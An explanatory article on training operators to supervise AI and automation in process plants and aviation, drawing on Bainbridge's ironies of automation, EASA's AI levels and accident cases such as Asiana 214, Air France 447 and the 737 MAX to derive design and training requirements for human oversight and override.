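# Training operators to supervise AI in safety-critical industries: skills, interfaces and shared control

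## The operator's job when AI shares control

An *operator* supervises or shares control of a continuous process and keeps it within safe limits. Pilots, air traffic controllers and control room staff at refineries and chemical plants are all operators. Automation has done parts of this work since the first autopilots, and it now includes artificial intelligence (AI) that learns its behaviour from data. The operator usually stays responsible for the result, and so has to notice when the AI is wrong and correct the problem.

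A distillation tower at Yokkaichi in Japan shows how the operator's job changes. The chemical company ENEOS Materials uses it to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. An AI now makes those adjustments, and the operators watch it, judge whether its moves make sense, and stop it if they do not. Adjusting the valves themselves had given the crew nearly 100 chances a day to learn how the tower responds.

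Engineers use the term *supervisory control* for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. A pilot, for example, enters a route into the flight computer and then checks that the aircraft follows it.

### Terms for the job and its errors

In *shared control*, operator and machine act on the same process at the same time. A pilot who banks an Airbus with the sidestick shares control with computers that keep the bank from getting too steep. In *traded control* they take turns, so either the autopilot flies or the pilot does. A *handover* is the transfer of control from the AI to the operator. It can be planned, as when a console operator takes a unit back before maintenance, or forced, as when the AI disengages because a level sensor has failed.

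A *mode* is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds to a given input. If an operator enters 40 into a flow controller, the controller aims for a flow of 40 units in automatic mode but opens the valve to 40 percent in manual mode. Operators who lose track of the mode are likely to experience an *automation surprise*, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, a pilot may expect the autopilot to level off at the selected altitude, then see the aircraft climb through it. Some surprises of this kind have ended in accidents.

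*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an air traffic controller sees two aircraft on the display, realises that they are converging at the same height, and expects them to pass too close in four minutes. Displays can help or hinder this awareness. *Transparency* is how well an interface shows what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A screen that shows only the present valve positions is not very transparent. It would be much more transparent if it also showed that the AI is cutting steam because more waste heat has become available, and will cut further in two minutes.

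*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An hourly check may be enough for a system that almost never errs but far too little for one that drifts twice a shift. Complacency can lead to an *omission error*, which is missing a problem because the automated system raised no alert, as when pressure rises in a vessel, no alarm sounds, and nobody checks. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a controller turns an aircraft onto a suggested heading that leads into a storm.

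Training should aim for *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting its output when it is not. Always trusting the system and always distrusting it are both failures of calibration. For example, an air traffic controller might accept a conflict-detection tool's advice in ordinary traffic, but work the problem out independently when thunderstorms have pushed aircraft onto routes the tool has rarely handled.

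### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why supervising an automated system is often no easier than controlling it by hand. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are the hard parts of the job, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. The two main tasks are monitoring the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

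Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge pointed to studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Such skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how large a correction to make and when. Because of this *skill decay*, an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at manual control. When the plant then responds badly, that operator has trouble telling a process fault from a clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

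Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People build up knowledge of a process by applying what they know and seeing the results, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often. They do not retain classroom theory without practical exercises. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once does not have that time and must act on minimal information.

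Asking the operator only to watch does not help much either. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making people keep a log is a poor remedy, since they can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the plant installed the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person can. The operator cannot check them one by one in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to approve them.

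So the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argued from a review, without a new experiment, and limited her argument to certain processes. She wrote that a process should shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap, and that only an automatic response will work if a failure develops within seconds. Her concern was with processes that are dangerous or costly to stop, where someone must stabilise them and has some minutes to do it. For these she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. That concern now applies at Yokkaichi, where the AI has run the tower for more than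 four years and an operator who joined after it took over may never have adjusted those two valves as a daily routine.

### EASA's levels of AI

How hard the supervisor's job is depends a great deal on what the AI may do without approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scale for this in a March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The scale is based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The concept paper covers Levels 1 to 3. The version of the scale that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities also includes a lower level, Level 0.

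| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Software that sorts sensor records in the background |
| 1A: Human augmentation | Helps the operator to take in or analyse information | Full | A predicted climb rate on a controller's display |
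| 1B: Human assistance | Helps the operator to choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A: Human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, under the operator's direction | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B: Human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions and carries them out, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot and renegotiates them in flight |
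| 3A: Safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the operator can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting | A supervisor of a drone fleet who ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B: Non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no operator involved | Not applicable | A drone that flies with nobody on watch |

The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA. The difference between Levels 2B and 3A matters most for training. At Level 2, the operator must be able to intervene in every decision or action of the AI. At Level 3A, the operator has only limited power to override the AI and waits for an alert before doing so.

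The level stays fixed during operation, unlike a mode. The company seeking approval for the system, called the applicant, assigns the level based on the system's full capability, even if crews often use less of it. EASA tells applicants to justify their choice and to assume the higher level when in doubt.

EASA wrote the scale for aviation, but it defines the levels by who decides and who acts, so it also fits a process plant fairly well. At ENEOS, the AI made recommendations for six months, and operators typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand, which corresponds to Level 1B. The AI then received direct control within rule-based limits. That is Level 2B if the operator's job is to follow the AI's moves and correct any of them, and closer to 3A if the job is to wait for an alarm and then switch the AI off. The two jobs require different training, even though the off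 switch is the same.

### What AI does in these industries now

Process plants have gone furthest in giving AI direct control. At Yokkaichi, AI runs the tower in routine production. In its first test, in January and February 2022, the AI ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, steam use was about 40 percent lower than under manual control. In March 2023, ENEOS and the supplier, Yokogawa, announced that the plant would formally adopt the system (Yokogawa, 2023). These figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The figures also don't show how well the operators would run the tower if the AI stopped working.

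A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that it had put several coordinated AI agents into service there. The agents directly control the unit that removes acid gas from the gas stream, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025).

Honeywell (2025) and TotalEnergies are testing a more modest assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It forecasts trouble and leaves the response to the console operator, which puts it at Level 1. The trial covers the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residue into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine reports that in early results the assistant successfully forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. That much warning is useful, but without a count of false warnings and missed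 events, operators have little basis for deciding how far to rely on the next forecast.

The current aviation examples are at an earlier stage. In the United States, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in September 2026 that AI would enter air traffic control gradually and would at first give controllers information, such as routes around bad weather, without making operational decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration had awarded a contract in June for AI software intended for its national command center (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). For the cockpit, Kairós Aeroespacial has a decision aid called FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainties. It was one of ten finalists in a competition at an EASA conference that same month (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The company says the pilot decides, which would make FOR-DEC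 AI a Level 1B system, and it is at the demonstration stage.

### How learned AI differs from conventional automation

A conventional autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. The rules can be complicated enough to baffle an experienced crew, but an engineer can look up why the system did what it did. A learned model gets its behaviour from data or from practice. At Yokkaichi, the team used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The software practised on a simulator that the team built from plant data. The engineers chose the data and the reward, and training produced the behaviour. They could test that behaviour, and they trained the model further when it was difficult to explain, but they had no complete specification to compare it with. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that requirements may not fully describe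 what a learned system does, and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it. No manual can therefore list everything such a system will do, so operators have to learn its behaviour partly by watching it work.

An AI system's *operating domain* is the range of conditions its makers designed and tested it for. For a distillation tower, it might cover outdoor temperature, feed rate and feed composition. EASA, which uses the term "operational domain", notes that the allowed range of one quantity may depend on the value of another. For example, the domain may include cold days and unusual feeds, but not an unusual feed on a cold day.

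A learned model generally keeps producing outputs outside its domain, and a wrong output may look just like a right one. Conventional automation can hide problems too. Bainbridge described controllers that compensate for a developing fault until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But a learned model's recommendation may be wrong even when every sensor works and the software runs normally. Some models can estimate how uncertain their outputs are, and EASA suggests feeding those estimates into monitoring functions. This helps only to the extent that the estimates remain reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before, and operators need to know what that extent is.

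Updates can also make an operator's knowledge of a model out of date. Engineers can usually list what they changed in conventional software, but retraining a model on new data can shift its behaviour in places nobody meant to touch, so the operator may no longer know where it tends to go wrong. A mismatch can also arise when the plant changes and the model does not. Yokogawa reported that ENEOS kept using the same model after its plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one tower, and operators of a different process would need to do their own checks.

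### An invented example: one column, one operator

The following example uses a fictional distillation column and invented numbers to make the problems concrete. The column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam heats the bottom, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, part of which flows back down. Ordinary controllers hold each flow and temperature at a target value called the setpoint.

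An AI adjusts these setpoints within 5 percent of values that the plant's engineers have fixed. One operator supervises the AI and can overwrite any setpoint or switch the AI off, which makes this a Level 2B system. A trip, a protective system that does not rely on the AI, shuts the column down 12 minutes after an uncorrected disturbance begins. (The match with the 12 minutes at Port Arthur is a coincidence.) ENEOS followed the same principle in its real tower, where "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", according to its manager Yoshiro Sakura.

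Suppose the feed changes to a composition the AI wasn't trained on. The column needs more heat, but the AI lowers the steam setpoint by 4 percent. Nothing blocks the move because it is inside the band, and no alarm sounds because no measurement has crossed its limit yet. The operator can catch the error only by knowing roughly what the column should be doing. The 12 minutes started when the feed changed, so an operator who notices the problem after seven minutes has five left to find the cause, choose a correction and let the column respond. If that isn't enough time, the trip shuts the column down safely, and the plant loses production until the crew restarts it.

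## What past accidents show about automation surprises

Real accidents are less orderly than the one in the invented column, where one thing went wrong and the operator had 12 minutes to find it. Official investigators have reconstructed some of them closely enough to show what the automation did, what the operators saw and believed, how they had been trained, and how much time they had. Five of the best-known cases, one of which covers two crashes, involved conventional automation, whose rules engineers could look up afterwards. These cases therefore probably understate how hard it is to supervise a learned model.

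### Asiana 214: the autothrottle stopped protecting speed

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco. The weather was clear and the automation worked as designed. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777, and he had never flown a visual approach in it without a radio glideslope, except in the simulator. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

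The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers to hold a selected speed, whether the autopilot or a pilot is flying. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it stopped doing so on that flight. Five miles out, the aircraft was well above its proper path. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has selected. Less than a minute earlier he had selected 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the approach, and he had apparently forgotten it, as the NTSB's William Bramble told Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*. So the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the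 levers where the pilot has put them and no longer controls speed.

The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. Neither they nor the relief first officer sitting behind them noticed it. The airline's procedures required the pilot flying to call out his mode selection, but he had not done so, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

All three told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to hold the approach speed. *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by the NTSB investigator Roger Cox, traces this belief to their training. The 777 has a "wakeup" feature that automatically engages the autothrottle when the speed drops too low, but it does not work in HOLD. Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, the training slides omitted it, and the simulator session showed only the wakeup working. One Asiana instructor had run into the exception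 several times and warned his students, including this pilot, but the warning never reached the airline's manuals or Boeing. The pilot still relied on the autothrottle despite the warning, which suggests that covering an AI's limits in a briefing may not be enough.

The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds. After the speed fell below the selected 137 knots, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The instructor pushed the levers forward at 28 seconds, when the aircraft was below 100 feet and could not climb away. In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox said that if the autothrottle's wakeup function had been available in HOLD mode, it would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact, which may have been enough.

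The autothrottle was only one factor in the accident. The NTSB put the badly managed descent first in its statement of probable cause and listed fatigue among the contributing factors. According to the slides for the NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation, Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The board concluded that with more hand flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

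### Air France 447: a forced handover at 35,000 feet

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a set of rules that no longer prevented a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were at the controls.

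The aircraft was flying normally at that moment, and the left-hand speed reading was false for only 29 seconds. The crew could have kept the pitch and thrust roughly steady and worked through the procedure for doubtful airspeed. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

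The pilots also had to take in a series of fault messages, none of which indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. Another alert sounded for 34 of those first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back indicating a climb. Later the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the computers rejected them, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speeds became valid.

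The BEA could only infer what the pilots believed from their voices and control movements. It thinks the pilot flying may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds into the stall warning, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the thrust to idle. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only under the normal control rules.

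All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in the simulator within the previous training season. Unlike the accident flight, that exercise produced no fault messages, and the BEA suggests this may explain why the pilots never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure they had practised. The safety case assumed that a pilot would react within seconds to a stall warning, which a pilot might hear only a few times in a career.

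The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had much less time than that to recover. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The BEA judged that after about two minutes, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. Bainbridge's point that operators take over when something has already gone wrong applies especially strongly here, because the false speeds that had disconnected the autopilot also appeared on the pilots' own displays.

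### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manuals

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they make the nose rise more readily when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a single sensor gave a high reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On two flights that crashed, the sensor gave false readings from around take-off. Lion Air flight 610 went into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

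In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the flight manuals and pilot training gave no guidance on MCAS. During the flight, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots saw messages that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The trim wheels beside their knees turned whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser, but they also turn in ordinary flight. The first officer spent part of the flight looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, so the crew seem to have thought they had an instrument problem. The captain could interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch, but it started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived about 11 minutes after take-off.

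The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, and that crew landed safely, though they did not know about MCAS either. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually switched off the electric trim motor and trimmed by hand with the wheel for the rest of the flight. Their maintenance log entry did not mention the shaking control column or the trim cut-out, which were the most useful facts.

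Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS partly because it expected them to treat any malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist. In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the certification, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the unwanted nose-down movement without the stall warning and disagreement messages that a failed sensor would also cause. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had counted on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

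The Ethiopian crew had been told about MCAS, because Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent out instructions after the Lion Air crash. They switched off the trim motor, but they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon going too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report contained too little about the crew's performance, including the thrust. The complaint is fair, but the crew's performance also counts against Boeing's assumption, because they had been given the right action in writing without any practice in the condition in which they would have to perform it.

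### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve was supposed to close again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. But the light was wired to the electrical command, so it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve.

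The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) described the other evidence available. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but after weeks of leakage the operators were used to high temperature readings. A gauge for the tank that caught the escaping coolant was on the back of the panel, out of their sight. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water. The operators reduced the flow because their training had taught them to judge the amount of coolant by the level in the pressuriser vessel, and never to let it fill completely. With the valve stuck open, that level rose even as the reactor lost water. Although the operators had much more time than the pilots, two hours and 22 minutes passed before someone closed a backup valve, and by then the core was severely damaged.

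A relief valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to send clear instructions to its customers, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident. The Asiana instructor's warning was lost in much the same way.

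### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators kept one, the cracking unit, running. Liquid flowed into one of its columns but could not get out because a control valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The column overfilled and liquid passed into the flare system, where a pipe broke. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

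Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the accident. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that the control room graphics gave no overview of the process and that there were too many alarms for the operators to respond effectively. According to a later HSE information sheet on alarm handling, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds.

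The alarm flood came late, though. For most of the five hours, the operators could have seen that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it if a screen had shown the two flows side by side. They also tried to keep the unit running when, in the HSE's judgement, they should have shut it down. Beyond alarms, the HSE therefore recommended displays that summarise how much material enters and leaves each part of the process, and training on when to shut down and how to work under the stress of an incident.

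### Sarter and Woods on mode errors

*How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), by the psychologist Nadine Sarter and the engineer David Woods, examined the kind of confusion that caught the Asiana crew about 20 years later. A *mode error* is an action that would be correct in one mode, taken while the system is in another. The paper argued that automation had changed how such errors arise. A simple device changes mode only when somebody switches it. A flight computer also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without touching anything. HOLD is a borderline case, since the pilot triggered it by moving the levers but did not know he was selecting a mode.

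For a 1992 paper, researchers surveyed 135 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 737 with a flight management computer, and watched crews learning to use it. In a study published in 1994, they had 20 pilots fly a simulated trip with tasks that tested their knowledge of the system. The pilots handled routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came in unusual situations under time pressure, where they lost track of the active mode or could not predict what the automation would do next. Routine flying had never exposed these gaps in their knowledge, and a routine check flight would not have either.

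Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched speed, altitude and the other basic readings much more than the labels that show the automation's mode. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice when the mode changed automatically. Some looked at a label and still did not work out what it meant for the aircraft, so telling pilots to watch the labels is unlikely to be enough. These studies used small groups on particular aircraft types, but their findings agree with one another and with what happened at San Francisco.

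### How often surprises happen

Automation surprises are common, and nearly all are harmless. In a 1989 NASA study, Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated aircraft. After more than a year of flying it, about 55 percent said the automation still surprised them, though the survey did not measure how often.

Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found an average of about three automation surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or height. At that rate, this would happen to a pilot less than once in three years. Pilots with less flying experience reported more surprises, as did pilots on duty for more than eight hours. The true rate may well be higher, because the figures depend on memory and people forget small surprises.

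At three surprises per pilot per year, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000, and each one shows where somebody's understanding of the automation is wrong. An organisation that collects reports of these surprises can find its equivalent of the HOLD exception without waiting for a crash. Collecting them would be even more useful with learned AI.

New users need the most attention. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automated flight system until they had used it on passenger flights for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of what they knew about the system came from those flights rather than the classroom.

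### What accident reports leave out

The wider record doesn't support switching all automation off, although an operator who read only accident reports might conclude that this is the safest course. Investigators don't write reports when automation prevents a crash. The 777 had been in service since 1995 without a fatal crash when Asiana 214 hit the seawall, and at Three Mile Island the automatic pumps were working correctly until people intervened.

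The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), set up jointly by the FAA and the industry, looked at safety and operational data more broadly. According to Cox's summary, it concluded that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and might be reluctant to intervene. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four pilots, who also thought that automation had made flying safer and easier. One called it "a dream" as long as everything goes to plan, but said that the trouble starts when the plan has to change.

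Accident reports can show how supervision breaks down, which is what training has to fix, but they can't show whether automation does more good than harm or how likely a given failure is. Near misses supply some of the missing evidence. Before Air France 447, other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and survived. When asked about it, they often said that they too had doubted the stall warning. The doubt was evidently widespread, and it was not enough on its own to cause a crash.

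Hindsight is harder to correct for. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a story ended judge the ending more predictable than people who do not. Someone reading about Asiana 214 knows to look for the word HOLD. In the cockpit it was one word on a display at a busy moment, and none of the three pilots noticed it. The pilots were not unusually ignorant of the feature. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA test pilot told investigators he had not understood it either, and that the head of training at a large 777 airline did not think it was widely known.

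But the risk of hindsight bias does not excuse every mistake. Airspeed is one of the first things any pilot learns to watch, and it was too low for 28 seconds. Cox himself finds it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted sooner. The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. The Asiana instructor's warning, the valve failure at Davis-Besse and the Boeing test pilot's ten-second response all came early enough to act on, and people could see that they mattered without knowing the outcome.

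### From failures to requirements

After Asiana 214, the NTSB asked for changes to both equipment and training. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, for low-energy alerts that suit the phase of flight, and for 777 training that explains and demonstrates when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for an expert panel to find out which methods of teaching automation work best, which suggests that the board did not think anyone knew. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana called for more manual flying, in training and on normal flights.

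The other cases can be treated the same way, and each failure has a close counterpart in a plant or cockpit that uses learned AI. A screen may show the setpoint the AI has requested while the valve is stuck. A failed sensor may mislead both the AI and the operator, as the blocked probes did. An update may add a behaviour that nobody tells the crew about.

Demonstrating the exceptions works less well for a learned model, because its developers cannot list every situation in which it fails, as Boeing could for the autothrottle wakeup. They can demonstrate the failures they have found, but operators also have to guard against the rest by watching the process itself. Cox similarly argues that the first priority of the Asiana 214 crew should have been the aircraft's speed and path, regardless of why the autothrottle had stopped working.

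| Failure | Design requirement | Training requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Asiana 214:** a protection was unavailable in one mode, and only a small label showed it | Keep the protection in every mode, or alert the operator when it is off and the process nears a limit | Demonstrate the known gaps in the simulator; practise regularly without the automation |
| **Air France 447:** automation disengaged because of false readings that also misled the crew | Name the failed input at the handover, and remove any guidance that depends on it | Practise taking over with the false readings and the full set of alarms, not a tidy version |
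| **737 MAX:** a function that pilots did not know about acted repeatedly on one faulty sensor | Compare independent sensors and limit repeated actions; measure reaction times with ordinary operators and realistic alerts | Teach every function that can act on the process; practise recognising and stopping it, including when the operator is late |
| **Three Mile Island:** a light showed the command to a valve, not its position | Show the measured position beside the command | Confirm important actions with a second, independent measurement; teach when a familiar indicator misleads |
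| **Milford Haven:** operators had more alarms than they could read and no overview of the process | Limit and rank alarms; show what enters and leaves each part of the process | Practise finding a fault from the overall balance, and deciding to shut down under pressure |

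## Deciding what the AI may do and what the operator keeps

Before an organisation can train operators or design their displays, it has to decide which parts of the work the AI will do. Engineers call this decision *function allocation*. An operator who approves each of the AI's actions in advance needs different skills from one who watches the AI act and stops it when necessary. Bainbridge warned that if nobody allocates the work deliberately, the operator is left with whatever tasks have not been automated.

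### Listing the functions

The standard method comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The designer lists the system's functions, such as keeping two aircraft apart, and divides each into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. The designer then decides how much of each stage to automate. For two converging aircraft, software might track their positions and predict the conflict on its own, then suggest three headings to the controller, who chooses one and radios it to the pilot.

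Designers compare possible allocations by estimating how each would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. If the software chose the heading too, the controller would save time, but would get less practice at choosing headings and might check fewer of them.

The list has to cover abnormal conditions. A list based on normal days would leave out the decision about whether to shut a unit down, which the Milford Haven operators got wrong.

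EASA sets four objectives for putting the result in writing, and they would suit a refinery as well as an aircraft:

- **CO-01:** identify everyone who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about their training and skills.
- **CO-02:** identify the goals and main tasks that each of them will carry out with the AI.
- **CO-03:** define what counts as part of the system.
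- **CO-04:** describe how people will operate it, including who does which task, the operating domain, and scenarios in which the AI performs badly.

CO-01 matters most for training because it requires designers to state what they expect of the operator. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds belongs in such a document, where a reviewer could have compared it with the ten seconds the test pilot took.

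EASA also distinguishes the *allocation scheme*, all the tasks the AI could ever receive, from the *allocation pattern*, the tasks it has at a given moment. An AI that manages altitude might control flaps, thrust and pitch during the climb but only speed in cruise. At Level 2 the scheme is fixed. The pattern follows a plan at Level 2A and can change in real time at Level 2B, so a Level 2B crew needs a way to see who currently has each task.

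### Setting limits and specifying the override

A rule such as "the AI controls the steam" doesn't specify how far, how fast or in what conditions the AI may change the flow. Each of these needs a numerical limit, which conventional software outside the learned model should enforce, as the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi do. The total change over time also needs a limit, because an AI that may cut steam by 1 percent every five minutes can cut it by about 12 percent in an hour. In the 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

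Designers can test some limits on automation before they build anything. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define a level of automation as the set of actions the automation may take. They treat the automation's work with a human as a game in which the human and the surroundings can make any move a model of them allows. Software searches for a strategy that keeps the system out of unsafe states whatever they do. If no such strategy exists, the designers change the permitted actions or refine the model of the human. The researchers tried this on a simplified driving task with a simulated driver. The strategy is guaranteed to be safe only for behaviour the model includes, and real operators will sometimes do something else.

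The override needs as much detail as the limits. The pilots' federation IFALPA, in IFALPA's *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, asks that taking control should require "no exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". The Ethiopian Airlines crew, who could not turn the trim wheel by hand at high speed, had an override that failed this test. A specification should state:

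- who may use the override, and with what single action;
- what the equipment does next, for example whether it holds the last setting or returns to a standard one;
- whether the AI can switch itself back on, as MCAS did five seconds after the captain released the switch;
- which measurement confirms that the override has worked.

### Approval or veto

With *advice and approval*, the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until the operator accepts it. With *action and veto*, the AI acts, at once or after a countdown, unless the operator stops it. The arrangements differ most when the operator is busy and does not respond, because the process then stays as it is under approval, while the AI's action goes ahead under veto. A designer can therefore ask which outcome would be safer.

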